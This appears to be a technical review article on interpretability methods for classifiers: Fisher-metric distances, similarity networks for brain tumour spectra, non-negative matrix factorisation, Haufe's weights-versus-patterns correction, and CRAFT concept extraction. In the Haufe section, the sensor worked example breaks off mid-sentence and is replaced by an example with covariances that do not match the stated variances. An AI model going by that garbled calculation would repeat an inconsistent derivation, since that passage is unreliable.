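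In *Fisher Networks*, Ruiz (2013) compared the three methods on 345 patients from a liver disorder dataset. Movable points gave distances 12 per cent shorter on average than straight lines but 21 per cent longer than hopping, and took 16 times as long to compute. Starting the movable points from the hopping route shortened that route by only another 3 per cent. Apart from small numerical errors, all these methods can only overestimate the true distance, because each measures a path that may not be the shortest.

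In an early test of the metric, Ruiz and colleagues simulated two classes with the same centre but different spreads (standard deviations 0.9 and 2). They trained a neural network on 10,000 cases per class, then classified 500 new cases by a vote among each case's nearest neighbours, using either ordinary or Fisher distance. With 40 variables, accuracy was 50 to 52 per cent using ordinary distance and about 94 per cent using Fisher distance.

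Ordinary distance failed here because, with 40 variables, cases in the spread-out class lie further from each other than from cases in the tight class. The average squared distances are 320 and 192, so nearly every new case had neighbours from the tight class. Irrelevant variables were not the cause, since all 40 mattered equally.

The 94 per cent also reflects the network more than the metric. The nearest neighbours by Fisher distance are mostly cases to which the network gives similar probabilities, so their vote largely repeats the network's prediction. With five variables, ordinary distance was more accurate by 9 to 15 percentage points, although the paper describes the two methods as similar in low dimensions. Errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into any distance derived from them.

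### Maps in the learned distance

In 2000, Samuel Kaski and Janne Sinkkonen proposed using this metric on data. The following year, with Jaakko Peltonen, they applied it to self-organising maps in a study of bankruptcy. The map algorithm needs little change. To find the winner for a case x, the program can choose the prototype m that minimises (x − m)ᵀ F(x) (x − m), which approximates the squared Fisher distance.

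Such a map gives more room to cases near the decision boundary. The two pneumonia patients who shared a unit in the previous section, with predicted risks of 0.57 and 0.39, are 0.36 apart in Fisher distance. If a row of 20 units covered the full range of 3.14 evenly, neighbouring units would be 0.16 apart, so these patients would be on different units. Patients with risks of 0.999 and 0.9999 are only 0.04 apart and would still share a unit, but the classifier gives them the same answer.

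If the analyst estimates p(c|x) from the recorded classes of nearby cases instead of taking it from the classifier, the map describes the data.

### Drawing a classifier's boundary in two dimensions

Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer, in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*, use the metric to draw a classifier's decision boundary on a flat picture. Their method has four steps:

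1. Project the cases onto a plane so that the layout reflects their Fisher distances.
2. Lay a regular grid of points over the plane.
3. Fit a function that maps each grid point back to a full set of values for the original variables, penalising errors most in directions that affect the class.
4. Run the classifier on these values and colour the grid with its answers.

Sampling only the plane takes a few thousand points, whereas a grid with ten values for each of 30 variables would take 10³⁰. But the picture shows only one slice through the data space, and the classifier may behave differently elsewhere.

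Schulz and colleagues check a picture by measuring the share of cases for which its colour matches the classifier's answer, which is a form of fidelity. They tested five projection methods, including self-organising maps, on support vector machines for three problems of 1,500 cases each: 26 printed letters, 13 speech sounds and ten handwritten digits. On all three problems, all five methods matched the classifier better with Fisher distances than with ordinary ones. When fitting the function in step 3, they held back a tenth of the cases at a time, but the projection had already used the labels of every case.

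A self-organising map can agree closely with the classifier and still misrepresent how the classes are arranged. In an artificial dataset, one cluster of class 2 lay between two clusters of class 1. An ordinary map agreed with the classifier on 99 per cent of cases but made class 2 look like two clusters. A map that used Fisher distances had the same agreement and correctly showed class 1 on both sides of class 2.

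High agreement between the picture and the classifier also doesn't mean that the classifier has learned anything. Schulz and colleagues gave 500 random points random labels and trained a support vector machine on them. It classified 51.5 per cent of the training points and 48 per cent of new points correctly, and the picture matched its predictions perfectly. A classifier this weak may give almost every point the same label, which any picture could reproduce.

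The source of the labels also changed what the pictures showed. In another artificial dataset, one class formed a tube with a gap in it. The classifier, with four prototypes per class, was too simple to detect the gap. A picture based on the recorded classes showed two well-separated pieces of tube and matched the classifier on 92 per cent of cases. One based on the classifier's probabilities brought the pieces close together and matched it on 95 per cent. The second picture revealed the classifier's mistake because it placed cases in the gap according to the classifier's output.

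A classification tree needs an extra step. Its probabilities jump at each threshold and are constant elsewhere, so F would be zero almost everywhere. Schulz and colleagues therefore smoothed the tree's outputs over nearby cases. On the digits, the resulting picture matched the tree in 92.3 per cent of cases, compared with 87.8 per cent for a picture based on the recorded digits.

Schulz and colleagues also used a picture to simplify a classifier. The picture appeared to show that a model with two prototypes for each digit had placed most pairs on top of each other, which suggested that most of the second prototypes were unnecessary. They tested this by retraining the model with one prototype per digit, and its accuracy on new cases fell only from 87.3 to 86.9 per cent.

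### Similarity networks and brain tumour spectra

In a similarity network, each case is a point linked to similar cases. *Constructing similarity networks using the Fisher information metric* (Ruiz, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2012) built such networks for brain tumours, using data modelled on magnetic resonance spectroscopy.

Magnetic resonance spectroscopy measures the chemical make-up of a small block of tissue without surgery. Hydrogen atoms in different molecules respond at slightly different frequencies, so each substance adds peaks at known places in the spectrum. Each spectrum in this study has 195 variables, each the signal intensity at one frequency.

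The study compares glioblastomas, which are aggressive tumours that start in the brain, with metastases, which have spread there from cancers elsewhere in the body. The two are hard to tell apart because dying tissue in both releases fats, whose large peaks often dominate the spectrum. Their average spectra differ clearly only in the height of the second main peak.

Ruiz and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the real spectra of each tumour type. They drew 78 artificial glioblastomas and 31 artificial metastases from these distributions and trained a neural network on all 109 cases. They then linked each case to its three nearest neighbours. The links formed a tangle with ordinary distance, but with Fisher distance the two types separated clearly and each split into small, compact groups.

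They also classified the training cases, and 100 new cases from the same distributions, by a vote among each case's k nearest neighbours.

| k | Training cases, ordinary | Training cases, Fisher | New cases, ordinary | New cases, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

For all values of k, Fisher distance scored 0.98 to 0.99 on training cases but only 0.77 to 0.82 on new ones. The network diagram showed the training cases, so it displayed the classifier's overfitting as structure. If the diagram had included the new cases, about a fifth of them would have appeared among tumours of the wrong type.

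Overfitting is easy with so few cases. A weighted sum of 195 variables can separate 109 cases perfectly, even if their classes are random, unless some of the data points are in special positions. A sufficiently flexible neural network could therefore have produced an equally tidy diagram from random labels. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that precise probabilities would need more data.

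On new cases, Fisher distance had an advantage of only one percentage point for k = 3, where each score had a standard error of about four points. The advantage grew to 12 points for k = 15. Part of that gap may come from the imbalance in the training set. It has more than twice as many glioblastomas as metastases, so a large group of ordinary neighbours will often be mostly glioblastomas.

Shuffling the labels can show whether a picture contains class structure that isn't in the data. Schulz and Hammer used this control in *Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction in Kernel Space* (2016) for data that come as similarities between cases, such as 1,068 sonatas by five composers. They estimated the class probabilities by smoothing the labels of similar cases, then classified each case by its nearest neighbour in the picture. After they corrected the similarities to behave like distances, the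 error on six datasets was 3 to 11 per cent with Fisher distance and 7 to 16 per cent without it. With shuffled labels and Fisher distance, the error rose to between 40 and 81 per cent, which showed that the method had not simply pulled cases with the same label together. The same control on the tumour data would have shown how much of the diagram came from overfitting.

### Explaining a prediction through similar cases

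Ruiz extended the networks to explain individual predictions. Every pair of cases gets a link of strength exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the strength falls with the distance D. A program finds groups of strongly linked cases and picks the most central member of each as a reference case. It predicts a case's class from a weighted average of the reference cases' scores, so a doctor can see which known patients contributed and how much.

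On six public datasets, three to ten reference cases were enough to come close to the neural network's accuracy. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on three datasets and fell most on glass identification, from 80.4 to 76.6 per cent. These figures include the cases used to develop the network, and Ruiz lists a test on cases kept out of training as future work.

An explanation can agree with the neural network even when its reference cases aren't medically similar to the patient. In the pneumonia example, the 90-year-old could serve as the reference case for the 30-year-old. The explanation would reproduce the predicted risk exactly, but the doctor would learn nothing about why a young patient with very rapid breathing was at risk.

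### How many directions count

The formulas above imply a limit on how much variety Fisher distance can reflect, but this limit is not a finding of the 2012 study.

The class probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The gradient of p(c|x) is p(c|x) g_c, which gives

Σ_c p(c|x) g_c = 0.

With C classes, each vector g_c is therefore a linear combination of the others, so together they span at most C − 1 dimensions. F is a weighted sum of the products g_c g_cᵀ, so its rank is also at most C − 1. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a small step has nonzero length.

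With two classes, the rank is at most 1. The tumour data have 195 variables, so at every point there are at least 194 independent directions in which a small step has zero length because the predicted probability stays the same. A path along which the probability never changes also has zero length, however much the spectrum changes.

For any two-class classifier with smooth probabilities, the distance between two cases with predicted probabilities p₁ and p₂ is therefore at least 2 |arcsin √p₂ − arcsin √p₁|. It equals this value if some path connects the cases along which the probability never changes direction. If every pair has such a path, this distance places all the cases on a single line, ordered by predicted probability.

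The distance can be larger when regions of equal probability are disconnected. Suppose a classifier gives infants and very old patients a risk of 0.9, and every path between the two groups passes through a risk of 0.1. The risk along the path falls and then rises again, which gives a length of 2 × 1.85 ≈ 3.71. The metric correctly separates the two high-risk groups, although both have the same predicted risk.

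### Were there subtypes of glioblastoma?

Ruiz and colleagues examined four of the small groups within the glioblastoma class and found that their average spectra differed in the heights of the two main peaks. They concluded that the groups were different subtypes of tissue, and that a doctor could classify a glioblastoma further by its place in the network.

The data cannot support this conclusion, because all the simulated glioblastomas came from one bell-shaped distribution with no subtypes built in. Even if real glioblastomas have subtypes, the simulation kept only their overall average and how the variables vary together.

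The groups need another explanation, and the simplest is chance. If 78 cases lie at random along a line and each is linked to its three nearest neighbours, unusually wide gaps will break the line into almost five groups on average. A gap breaks the line if it is wider than the next three gaps to its left combined and also wider than the next three to its right combined, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Glioblastomas that differ only in predicted probability should therefore form several compact groups.

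Differences in probability could also explain the average spectra. A group about which the classifier is less certain will tend to look more like a metastasis, and the two types differ most at the second peak. The study reports each group's average spectrum but not its average class probability, which would test this explanation directly.

Another possibility is that the neural network has formed disconnected regions of high probability in the data space, which is especially likely when it overfits. Such regions can also arise without overfitting, for example when a widely spread class lies on both sides of a narrow one. They would be a real property of the classifier, but still not subtypes of tissue in these data.

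The computed distances may also be too long. The 2012 study used movable points, which can settle on a path that is shorter than similar paths but not the shortest overall. Two glioblastomas with equal probabilities might then seem far apart even though a path of length zero connects them. An analyst can check for this by comparing each computed distance with the minimum given by the arcsine formula. If the distance is much longer than the minimum, searching for a path at constant probability can help to tell a true island from a poor approximation.

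The same check would be useful for Ruiz's later network of sonar echoes from two classes. The network forms a C, with clear cases at both ends and doubtful ones in the middle. If every distance equalled the minimum, a perfect projection would be a straight line, so the bend must come from disconnected regions, paths that are too long or an imperfect projection.

### Three classes

With three classes, Fisher distance can reflect movement in two directions at each point. In *Music genre profiling based on Fisher manifolds and Probabilistic Quantum Clustering*, Casaña-Eslava, Jarman and colleagues applied it to about 4,800 songs labelled jazz, rap or pop-rock. Their neural network used 16 measurements of each song's sound and classified 72.5 per cent of test songs correctly.

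Two dimensions captured about 97 per cent of the variation in the Fisher distances, while ordinary distances would have needed at least four or five to capture 80 per cent. Casaña-Eslava and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the data, which made simple boundaries as good as complicated ones. The rank argument gives a more general reason, since three classes allow at most two directions at any point, however clean the data. Representing the distances in flat space can still take a few more dimensions, because the surface they describe may be curved or folded.

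The songs formed a triangle, with dense clusters near the corners. The three purest clusters were 91 per cent rap, 85 per cent pop-rock and 82 per cent jazz, while no genre made up more than 60 per cent of any of the three clusters in between. One Rolling Stones song, "Cherry Oh Baby", lay halfway between pop-rock and rap, and Casaña-Eslava and colleagues say that listening to it confirmed its position.

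If a song lies between two corners, the network gave both genres a substantial probability. The song may mix the genres, or the 16 measurements may be too crude to tell which one it belongs to. With more than a quarter of test songs misclassified, both explanations are likely to apply to many songs, and listening to one chosen song cannot show which is more common. To find out, listeners could rate a random sample from the middle of the triangle without knowing where the network had placed each song.

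## Blind signal separation and the sources behind a classification

A song that lies between jazz and rap may contain some of each. Blind signal separation tries to work out from such mixtures what each source sounds like alone and how much of it each song contains. Brain tumours pose the same problem because each magnetic resonance spectrum records the chemistry of a cube of tissue, 1.5 to 2 cm on each side, that can contain both growing and dead tissue.

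### Two unknown tables

Suppose growing tissue gives a signal of 4 at the frequency of choline, a substance common in fast-growing cells, and 1 at the frequency of fat, while dead tissue gives 1 and 5. A cube of 70 per cent growing and 30 per cent dead tissue then gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 for choline and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 for fat. The analyst sees only the pair (3.1, 2.2) and similar pairs for other patients, and has to work out each tissue's signals and the percentages from them.

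Let X be a table with one column per case and one row per variable. A separation method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to X:

X ≈ SH.

Each column of S is a source, and H, the mixing matrix, gives the amount of each source in each case. For 98 tumours, 195 frequencies and two sources, X has 19,110 numbers, S has 390 and H has 196.

A good fit does not determine S and H uniquely, because with k sources, any invertible k by k matrix Q gives another pair, SQ and Q⁻¹H, with the same product. Every separation method therefore needs assumptions that rule out most of these pairs.

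### Three sets of assumptions

*Blind Source Separation Methods for Deconvolution of Complex Signals in Cancer Biology* (Zinovyev, Kairov and colleagues, 2013) introduces the problem with the example of a party where several microphones each record every voice, at a loudness that depends on distance. A program then tries to recover the separate voices. Independent component analysis assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. It looks for sources whose values are as far as possible from a bell-shaped distribution, because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. The method works less well for a choir, because its members sing together and their voices are not independent.

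With tumours, each patient corresponds to a microphone and each tissue to a voice. The tissues' spectra are probably not independent, because growing and dead tissue contain many of the same substances and their spectra partly rise and fall together. An analyst can instead require the amounts of tissue to be independent across patients, but the tissue shares in a cube add up to one, so more of one tissue means less of the others. Independent component analysis also allows negative amounts, such as minus 20 per cent dead tissue, which a doctor cannot interpret.

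Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every number in S and H to be zero or more, so sources can only add to one another. This suits amounts of molecules, but not all tumour spectra. The shape of a spectrum depends on the echo time, a delay between exciting the tissue and recording its signal. At a short echo time (20 to 32 milliseconds) the peaks point up, but at a long one (135 to 144 milliseconds) a few, such as that of lactate, point down. Ortega-Martorell, Lisboa and colleagues point out in *Non-negative matrix factorisation methods for the spectral decomposition of MRS data* that setting the negative values to zero would lose information that may help to tell tumours apart.

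The convex form avoids this problem. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, build the sources from the cases themselves:

X ≈ XWH, with W and H non-negative.

The sources are S = XW, so each one is a sum of observed cases with non-negative weights. X may contain negative numbers and can be any table, including a table of a neural network's activations (see the next section).

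Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with seven cases and five variables. K-means clustering, which divides cases into groups around their averages, put three cases in one group and four in the other. After scaling to equal length, the convex sources differed from the two group averages by 0.08, compared with 0.53 for a version that left the sources unrestricted. The convex version's fitting error was about 10 per cent higher. *Convex NMF on Non-Convex Massiv Data* reports another drawback: when the data consist of several low-dimensional pieces, the sources become less meaningful as representatives of groups.

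To fit the model, the program adjusts W and H in turn, multiplying each entry by a non-negative factor. No step increases the error, but the program can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Different starting values can therefore give different sources. Zinovyev and colleagues describe the common precaution of repeating the extraction hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the components that recur.

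### Exact answers that disagree

Take two cases with values (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). They could be mixtures of two pure sources, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in proportions of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. They could equally be two pure sources themselves, with no mixing at all:

| | Sources | Amounts in case 1 | Amounts in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixtures | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
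| Two pure cases | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Both answers fit the measurements exactly and contain no negative numbers. The same is true of many answers in between, such as the sources (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) mixed in proportions of two to one and one to two. Measuring the same two cases more precisely would not show which answer is right, so a pathologist who wanted to know whether the tumours were mixed would need other evidence.

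The convex form always gives the unmixed answer here. Both cases have a ratio of first value to second between 0.67 and 1.5. Adding them with non-negative weights keeps the ratio in that range, so no convex source can equal (1, 0). Reaching (1, 0) would take 3 × (0.6, 0.4) − 2 × (0.4, 0.6), which has a negative weight.

With more variables, too, the non-negative combinations of the observed cases form a cone, and every convex source lies inside it. If every glioblastoma in a database contains some growing tissue, the spectrum of pure dead tissue may lie outside the cone, where no choice of W can recover it. Repeating the extraction would not reveal the error, because the best fit in the two-case example is the same every time, whether or not the true tissues are purer.

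### When only one answer fits

The sources can be listed in any order, and doubling a source while halving its amounts produces the same data. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) therefore treats a factorisation as unique if all exact factorisations of the same data agree apart from the order and scale of the sources.

One useful condition is separability, which requires at least one pure case for every source. The early uniqueness results combined it with a certain pattern of zeros in the sources. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a more relaxed condition. An exact non-negative factorisation is unique if the number of sources equals the rank of X and both tables are "sufficiently scattered". For H, this means that the non-negative combinations of its columns include every non-negative list of amounts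 h₁ to h_k with

h₁ + … + h_k ≥ √(k − 1) × √(h₁² + … + h_k²).

It also means no other set of k perpendicular axes encloses all the columns. The rows of S must meet the same two requirements.

With two sources, every non-negative pair satisfies the inequality, so the condition is no weaker than separability. Each source must have a pure case and a variable in which the other source is absent. Neither answer in the two-case example meets both requirements.

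With three sources, the condition can hold without any pure cases. If the corners of a triangle represent the pure sources and each case is placed inside it according to its proportions, the cases have to surround the circle that touches all three sides. Six cases that each mix two sources 70 to 30 surround it, but six 60 to 40 mixtures do not, because the circle extends to points with 67 per cent of one source.

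*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) argues that both tables are unlikely to be scattered enough in practice, because the sources often are not, even though the amounts often are. The sources in tumour spectra are probably not scattered enough, since tissues share many substances and their peaks overlap. One response is to choose, among all the sources that fit, those that enclose the smallest volume. *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (2019) proves that only the true amounts then need to be sufficiently scattered. In the two-case example, this method selects the cases themselves as the sources, which is correct only if those cases are pure.

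Independent component analysis requires the sources to be independent and at most one of them to have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two independent Gaussian signals with equal spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other. The cloud looks the same however the axes are rotated, so the data cannot show which directions correspond to the sources.

### Letting a classifier guide the separation

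Ruiz, Jarman and colleagues (2012), in *Towards interpretable classifiers with blind signal separation*, used a classifier to guide the choice of sources. *Towards interpretable classifiers* reports good accuracy on difficult artificial data modelled on real measurements. Ortega-Martorell, Ruiz and colleagues (2013), in *A Novel Semi-Supervised Methodology for Extracting Tumor Type-Specific MRS Sources*, then applied the method to patients. It has three stages:

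1. **Measure.** Train a neural network to tell the tumour types apart, and calculate the Fisher distance, which grows with the change in the network's class probabilities, between every pair of tumours.
2. **Place.** Give each tumour new coordinates so that ordinary straight-line distances match the Fisher distances as closely as possible. Factorisation adds and scales cases, and for that it needs coordinates as well as distances.
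3. **Factorise.** Apply the convex form to the new coordinates, and label each tumour by the source with the largest amount.

W gives each source in the new coordinates as a weighted sum of patients, so applying the same weights to the patients' original spectra converts the source into a spectrum. Ortega-Martorell and colleagues do not state this step explicitly, but it is the natural way to interpret the sources.

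In an idealised case with two classes, Fisher distances can place all the tumours on a single line, ordered by predicted probability. Suppose four tumours lie at −2, −1, 1 and 2. One source at any negative position and one at any positive position reproduce all four positions exactly. The negative source could therefore be the tumour at −2, the one at −1 or any average of the two, and each choice gives a different spectrum.

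Which of them the method reaches then depends on the starting values. Ortega-Martorell and colleagues started from K-means groups, giving equal weights to all members of a group and smaller weights to all other cases. In one dimension, the updating rule multiplies the weights of all cases on the same side of zero by the same factor, so if the groups divide at zero, the members of a group keep equal weights. Each source then becomes the average spectrum of the tumours that the network places on one side of zero, perhaps with some of the others mixed in. With more than one dimension the result is less clear-cut, but the sources are probably still drawn towards group averages.

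### The tumour study

The 2013 study used 196 cases. An international database supplied 146 for building the model, and three centres in Barcelona supplied the other 50 as an independent test set. The tumours were glioblastomas, metastases and low-grade astrocytomas. Low-grade astrocytomas grow into normal brain tissue and can later turn into glioblastomas. Most patients in the database had spectra at both echo times.

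The table compares the convex form alone with the three-stage method for astrocytoma versus glioblastoma, using two sources. Ortega-Martorell and colleagues tried three programs for placing the tumours, so the three-stage results are given as ranges. The correlations are between each source and the mean spectrum of its class.

| | Long echo, convex form alone | Long echo, three stages | Short echo, convex form alone | Short echo, three stages |
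|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, astrocytoma source | 0.977 | 0.947–0.997 | 0.988 | 0.741–0.994 |
| Correlation, glioblastoma source | 0.607 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.979 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Training accuracy (%) | 55.1 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 97.2–98.1 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 40.0 | 65.0–67.5 | 80.0 | 77.5–85.0 |
| Test glioblastomas recognised, of 30 | 6 | 16–17 | 22 | 21–24 |

At long echo time, the classifier's guidance raised training accuracy by 43 percentage points and test accuracy by 25 to 27.5 points. At short echo time, where the convex form alone already did well, the results with guidance ranged from one fewer test patient classified correctly to two more.

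Thirty of the 40 test tumours were glioblastomas, so labelling every tumour a glioblastoma would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than the three-stage method at long echo time. The method recognised all ten astrocytomas, which that rule would have missed, but it labelled 13 or 14 of the 30 glioblastomas as low-grade, an error that could delay treatment of an aggressive tumour.

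Ortega-Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method prevents overfitting and that readers should judge it by the test results. Overfitting to individual patients may not fully explain those results, though. The team trained the network on two thirds of the database, yet at long echo time the method mislabelled only two of all 98 tumours, so even if both errors were in the remaining third, it labelled about 31 of those 33 tumours correctly. Unless the team also used that third to choose the network, differences between hospitals or in how the method labels new cases probably contributed.

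Extracting a third source, without any class information, gave much of the same improvement. The convex form could then represent glioblastomas with two sources, one for growing tissue and one for dead tissue. Test accuracy at long echo time rose from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 65 to 67.5 per cent for the three-stage method with two sources. At short echo time it reached 90 per cent, higher than any three-stage result for this problem. Some of the apparent benefit of the classifier's guidance therefore comes from comparing it with a model that had too few sources.

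For distinguishing glioblastoma from metastasis at long echo time, the best three-stage version raised training accuracy from 60.6 to 97.2 per cent. Test accuracy rose only from 80 to 82.5 per cent, which amounts to one more patient classified correctly.

### Why the sources matched the class means

A correlation of 0.999 with the mean glioblastoma spectrum does not prove that the method has found what glioblastoma is made of, because a class mean is itself a mixture. If glioblastomas averaged 40 per cent growing and 60 per cent dead tissue, their mean would be (2.2, 3.4), using the invented values from the start of this section. A method that recovered the tissues perfectly would return (4, 1) and (1, 5), neither of which matches that mean. A source that did match it would represent the typical patient in the class, but might not match any tissue in the tumour.

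The three-stage method was likely to produce such sources because the network had learned to separate the classes. When most of the tumours on one side of the network's boundary have the right label, their average is close to the class mean. The high correlation therefore shows that the method separated the training classes well, which the training accuracy already showed.

Correlation is also a lenient measure for these spectra. At short echo time, the correlation between the mean spectra of glioblastomas and metastases is 0.989. A source identical to the metastasis mean would therefore score 0.989 as a glioblastoma source.

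A method can also label tumours correctly when a source does not closely match its class mean. With one of the placing programs, the astrocytoma source at short echo time had a correlation of only 0.741 with its class mean, yet the method labelled all 22 astrocytomas correctly. Ortega-Martorell and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the placing program. The starting weights may have contributed, since they give some weight to patients outside the group. Even if the 22 astrocytomas and 86 glioblastomas were grouped perfectly, glioblastomas would make up 39 per cent of the total weight in the starting astrocytoma source, while astrocytomas would make up only 4 per cent in the starting glioblastoma source.

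Ortega-Martorell and colleagues found that the sources extracted without class information described the tissues better. One resembled the growing tissue of astrocytomas and another the mostly dead tissue of aggressive tumours. They also wanted sources close to the class means because they believed clinicians trust those more. This conflicts with their aim of describing tissues, since moving a source towards a class mean can make it resemble a tissue less.

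The unguided sources need checking too. The team extracted three sources from glioblastomas and metastases together, and interpreted the first as glioblastoma without dead tissue. At short echo time, this source was the largest in 15 per cent of glioblastomas, which they compared with the 5 to 8 per cent of glioblastomas that develop from lower-grade tumours. At long echo time, it was the largest in 50 per cent, although nearly all the patients were the same. The tissue in a tumour does not change with the echo time, so at least one of these percentages is a poor guide to how common the subtype is. Measuring the proportions of growing and dead tissue in biopsies from the same places would test this interpretation directly.

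### Weights and patterns

An expert who skips the separation and reads a classifier's weights as a picture of the signal it detects can be badly misled. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They describe a hypothetical surgeon who uses the weights to decide which brain tissue to remove, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should come out.

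Suppose two sensors record brain activity. Sensor 1 picks up the signal of interest, s, plus interference from the heartbeat, d. Sensor 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best linear classifier uses x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although sensor 2 contains none of the signal and serves only to cancel the heartbeat.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel that does not separate the classes on its own. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different means on channel 1 and the same mean on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

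Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a classifier with one output ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, they convert the filter w into a pattern a by

a = Σw / var(ŝ),

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels. Each entry of a is the covariance of one channel with the output, divided by the variance of the output. If s has variance 1, d has variance 4 and the two are independent, then

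Consider a linear model with two input channels, whose covariance matrix is Σ = [5 4; 4 4], and weights w = (1, −1). The estimated source ŝ = wᵀx has variance var(ŝ) = 1, so its activation pattern is a = Σw / var(ŝ) = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The second channel has a weight of −1 even though its covariance with the estimated source is zero.

The pattern correctly places the signal in sensor 1 only.

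They also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped the signal. The weights of ordinary logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but the weights were still large in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. After correction, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three classifiers.

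The correction depends on how well the classifier isolates the signal. If the weights in the sensor example were 1 and −0.5, the output would be s + 0.5d, with variance 2. The pattern would become (1.5, 1), and the signal would wrongly appear to be present in sensor 2 as well. Haufe and colleagues advise checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

Correlated signals cause a different problem. Suppose a third sensor records another brain process that has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with s. The classifier x₁ − x₂ ignores this sensor, but the pattern gives it a value of 0.8. Haufe and colleagues accept this, because the sensor does carry information about the signal. A surgeon would still need to know which of the two processes produces the brain function at risk. The formula also applies only to linear models, so it cannot turn a neural network's weights into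 patterns.

The corrected pattern sometimes contains hardly any information about the classifier. If the weights come from least squares, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the class label. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means, which an analyst could calculate without training a classifier. In the simulation, the covariances alone matched the true pattern about as well as the corrected weights did.

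Weights and patterns therefore serve different purposes. If sensor 2 rises by 1 while sensor 1 stays the same, the classifier's output falls by 1, as the weight of −1 indicates. Someone reading the pattern (1, 0) would wrongly expect no change. The surgeon who wants to find the signal needs the pattern, but an engineer who wants to know how a faulty sensor would affect the classifier needs the weights.

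The tumour sources are patterns too, because they show what a typical case on each side of the boundary looks like. Suppose two networks give every patient the same probabilities, but one relies on a lipid peak and the other on a second peak that rises and falls with it. If the Fisher distances follow those probabilities, both networks will have the same sources, which will show both peaks. A clinician could not tell from these sources which network would fail if an artefact distorted only one peak. To find out, an analyst would have to alter each peak separately and see how each network's probabilities change.

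## Separating a neural network's activations into parts

A separation method can work on the activations of one layer of a network instead of the original measurements, as a self-organising map can. It then describes each case as a mixture of activation patterns, each of which may correspond to a concept that the network uses, such as fur or wheels. To test a pattern, the analyst can reduce its amount, pass the altered activations through the later layers and see how the output changes.

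### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply this idea to image classifiers. To explain the class "chain saw", their method works as follows:

1. **Select.** Collect the images that the network labels "chain saw", including those it labels wrongly.
2. **Crop.** Cut out random pieces of these images and enlarge each to full size, so that a piece can show mainly one thing.
3. **Record.** Run the pieces through the network up to a chosen layer. The activations there must be zero or more, as they are in many image networks.
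4. **Factorise.** Split the table of activations, A, by non-negative matrix factorisation: A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and U gives its amount in each piece. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts.
5. **Measure.** Estimate how strongly each concept affects the network's output.
6. **Show.** Display the pieces with the largest amounts of each concept, and a heat map of where it occurs in a given image.

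The main concepts for "chain saw" appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. People name the concepts by looking at the pieces. Four of the six are not parts of a saw, so an expert can use the method to spot a network that relies on an object's surroundings.

In another example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling. Editing the trousers in the photograph would test this explanation.

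For step 5, the program multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1 and records the output Y. The concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the output depends on both concepts together, so that Y = M₁ × M₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. These two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect of the concepts.

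On 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that removing concepts in the order of these indices lowered the output faster than removing them in the order of an older score based on gradients. But the indices are calculated from UWᵀ, not A, so they omit the effect of anything the network relies on that the factorisation leaves out. An analyst can check for this by comparing the network's outputs for UWᵀ and A.

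### Tests with people

Fel and colleagues tested whether the concepts help people by asking online participants to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answer for seven new images without explanations. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions. ACE is an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images.

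| Task | No explanation | Best of six heat-map methods | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (biased classifier) | 61.6 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 94.5 |
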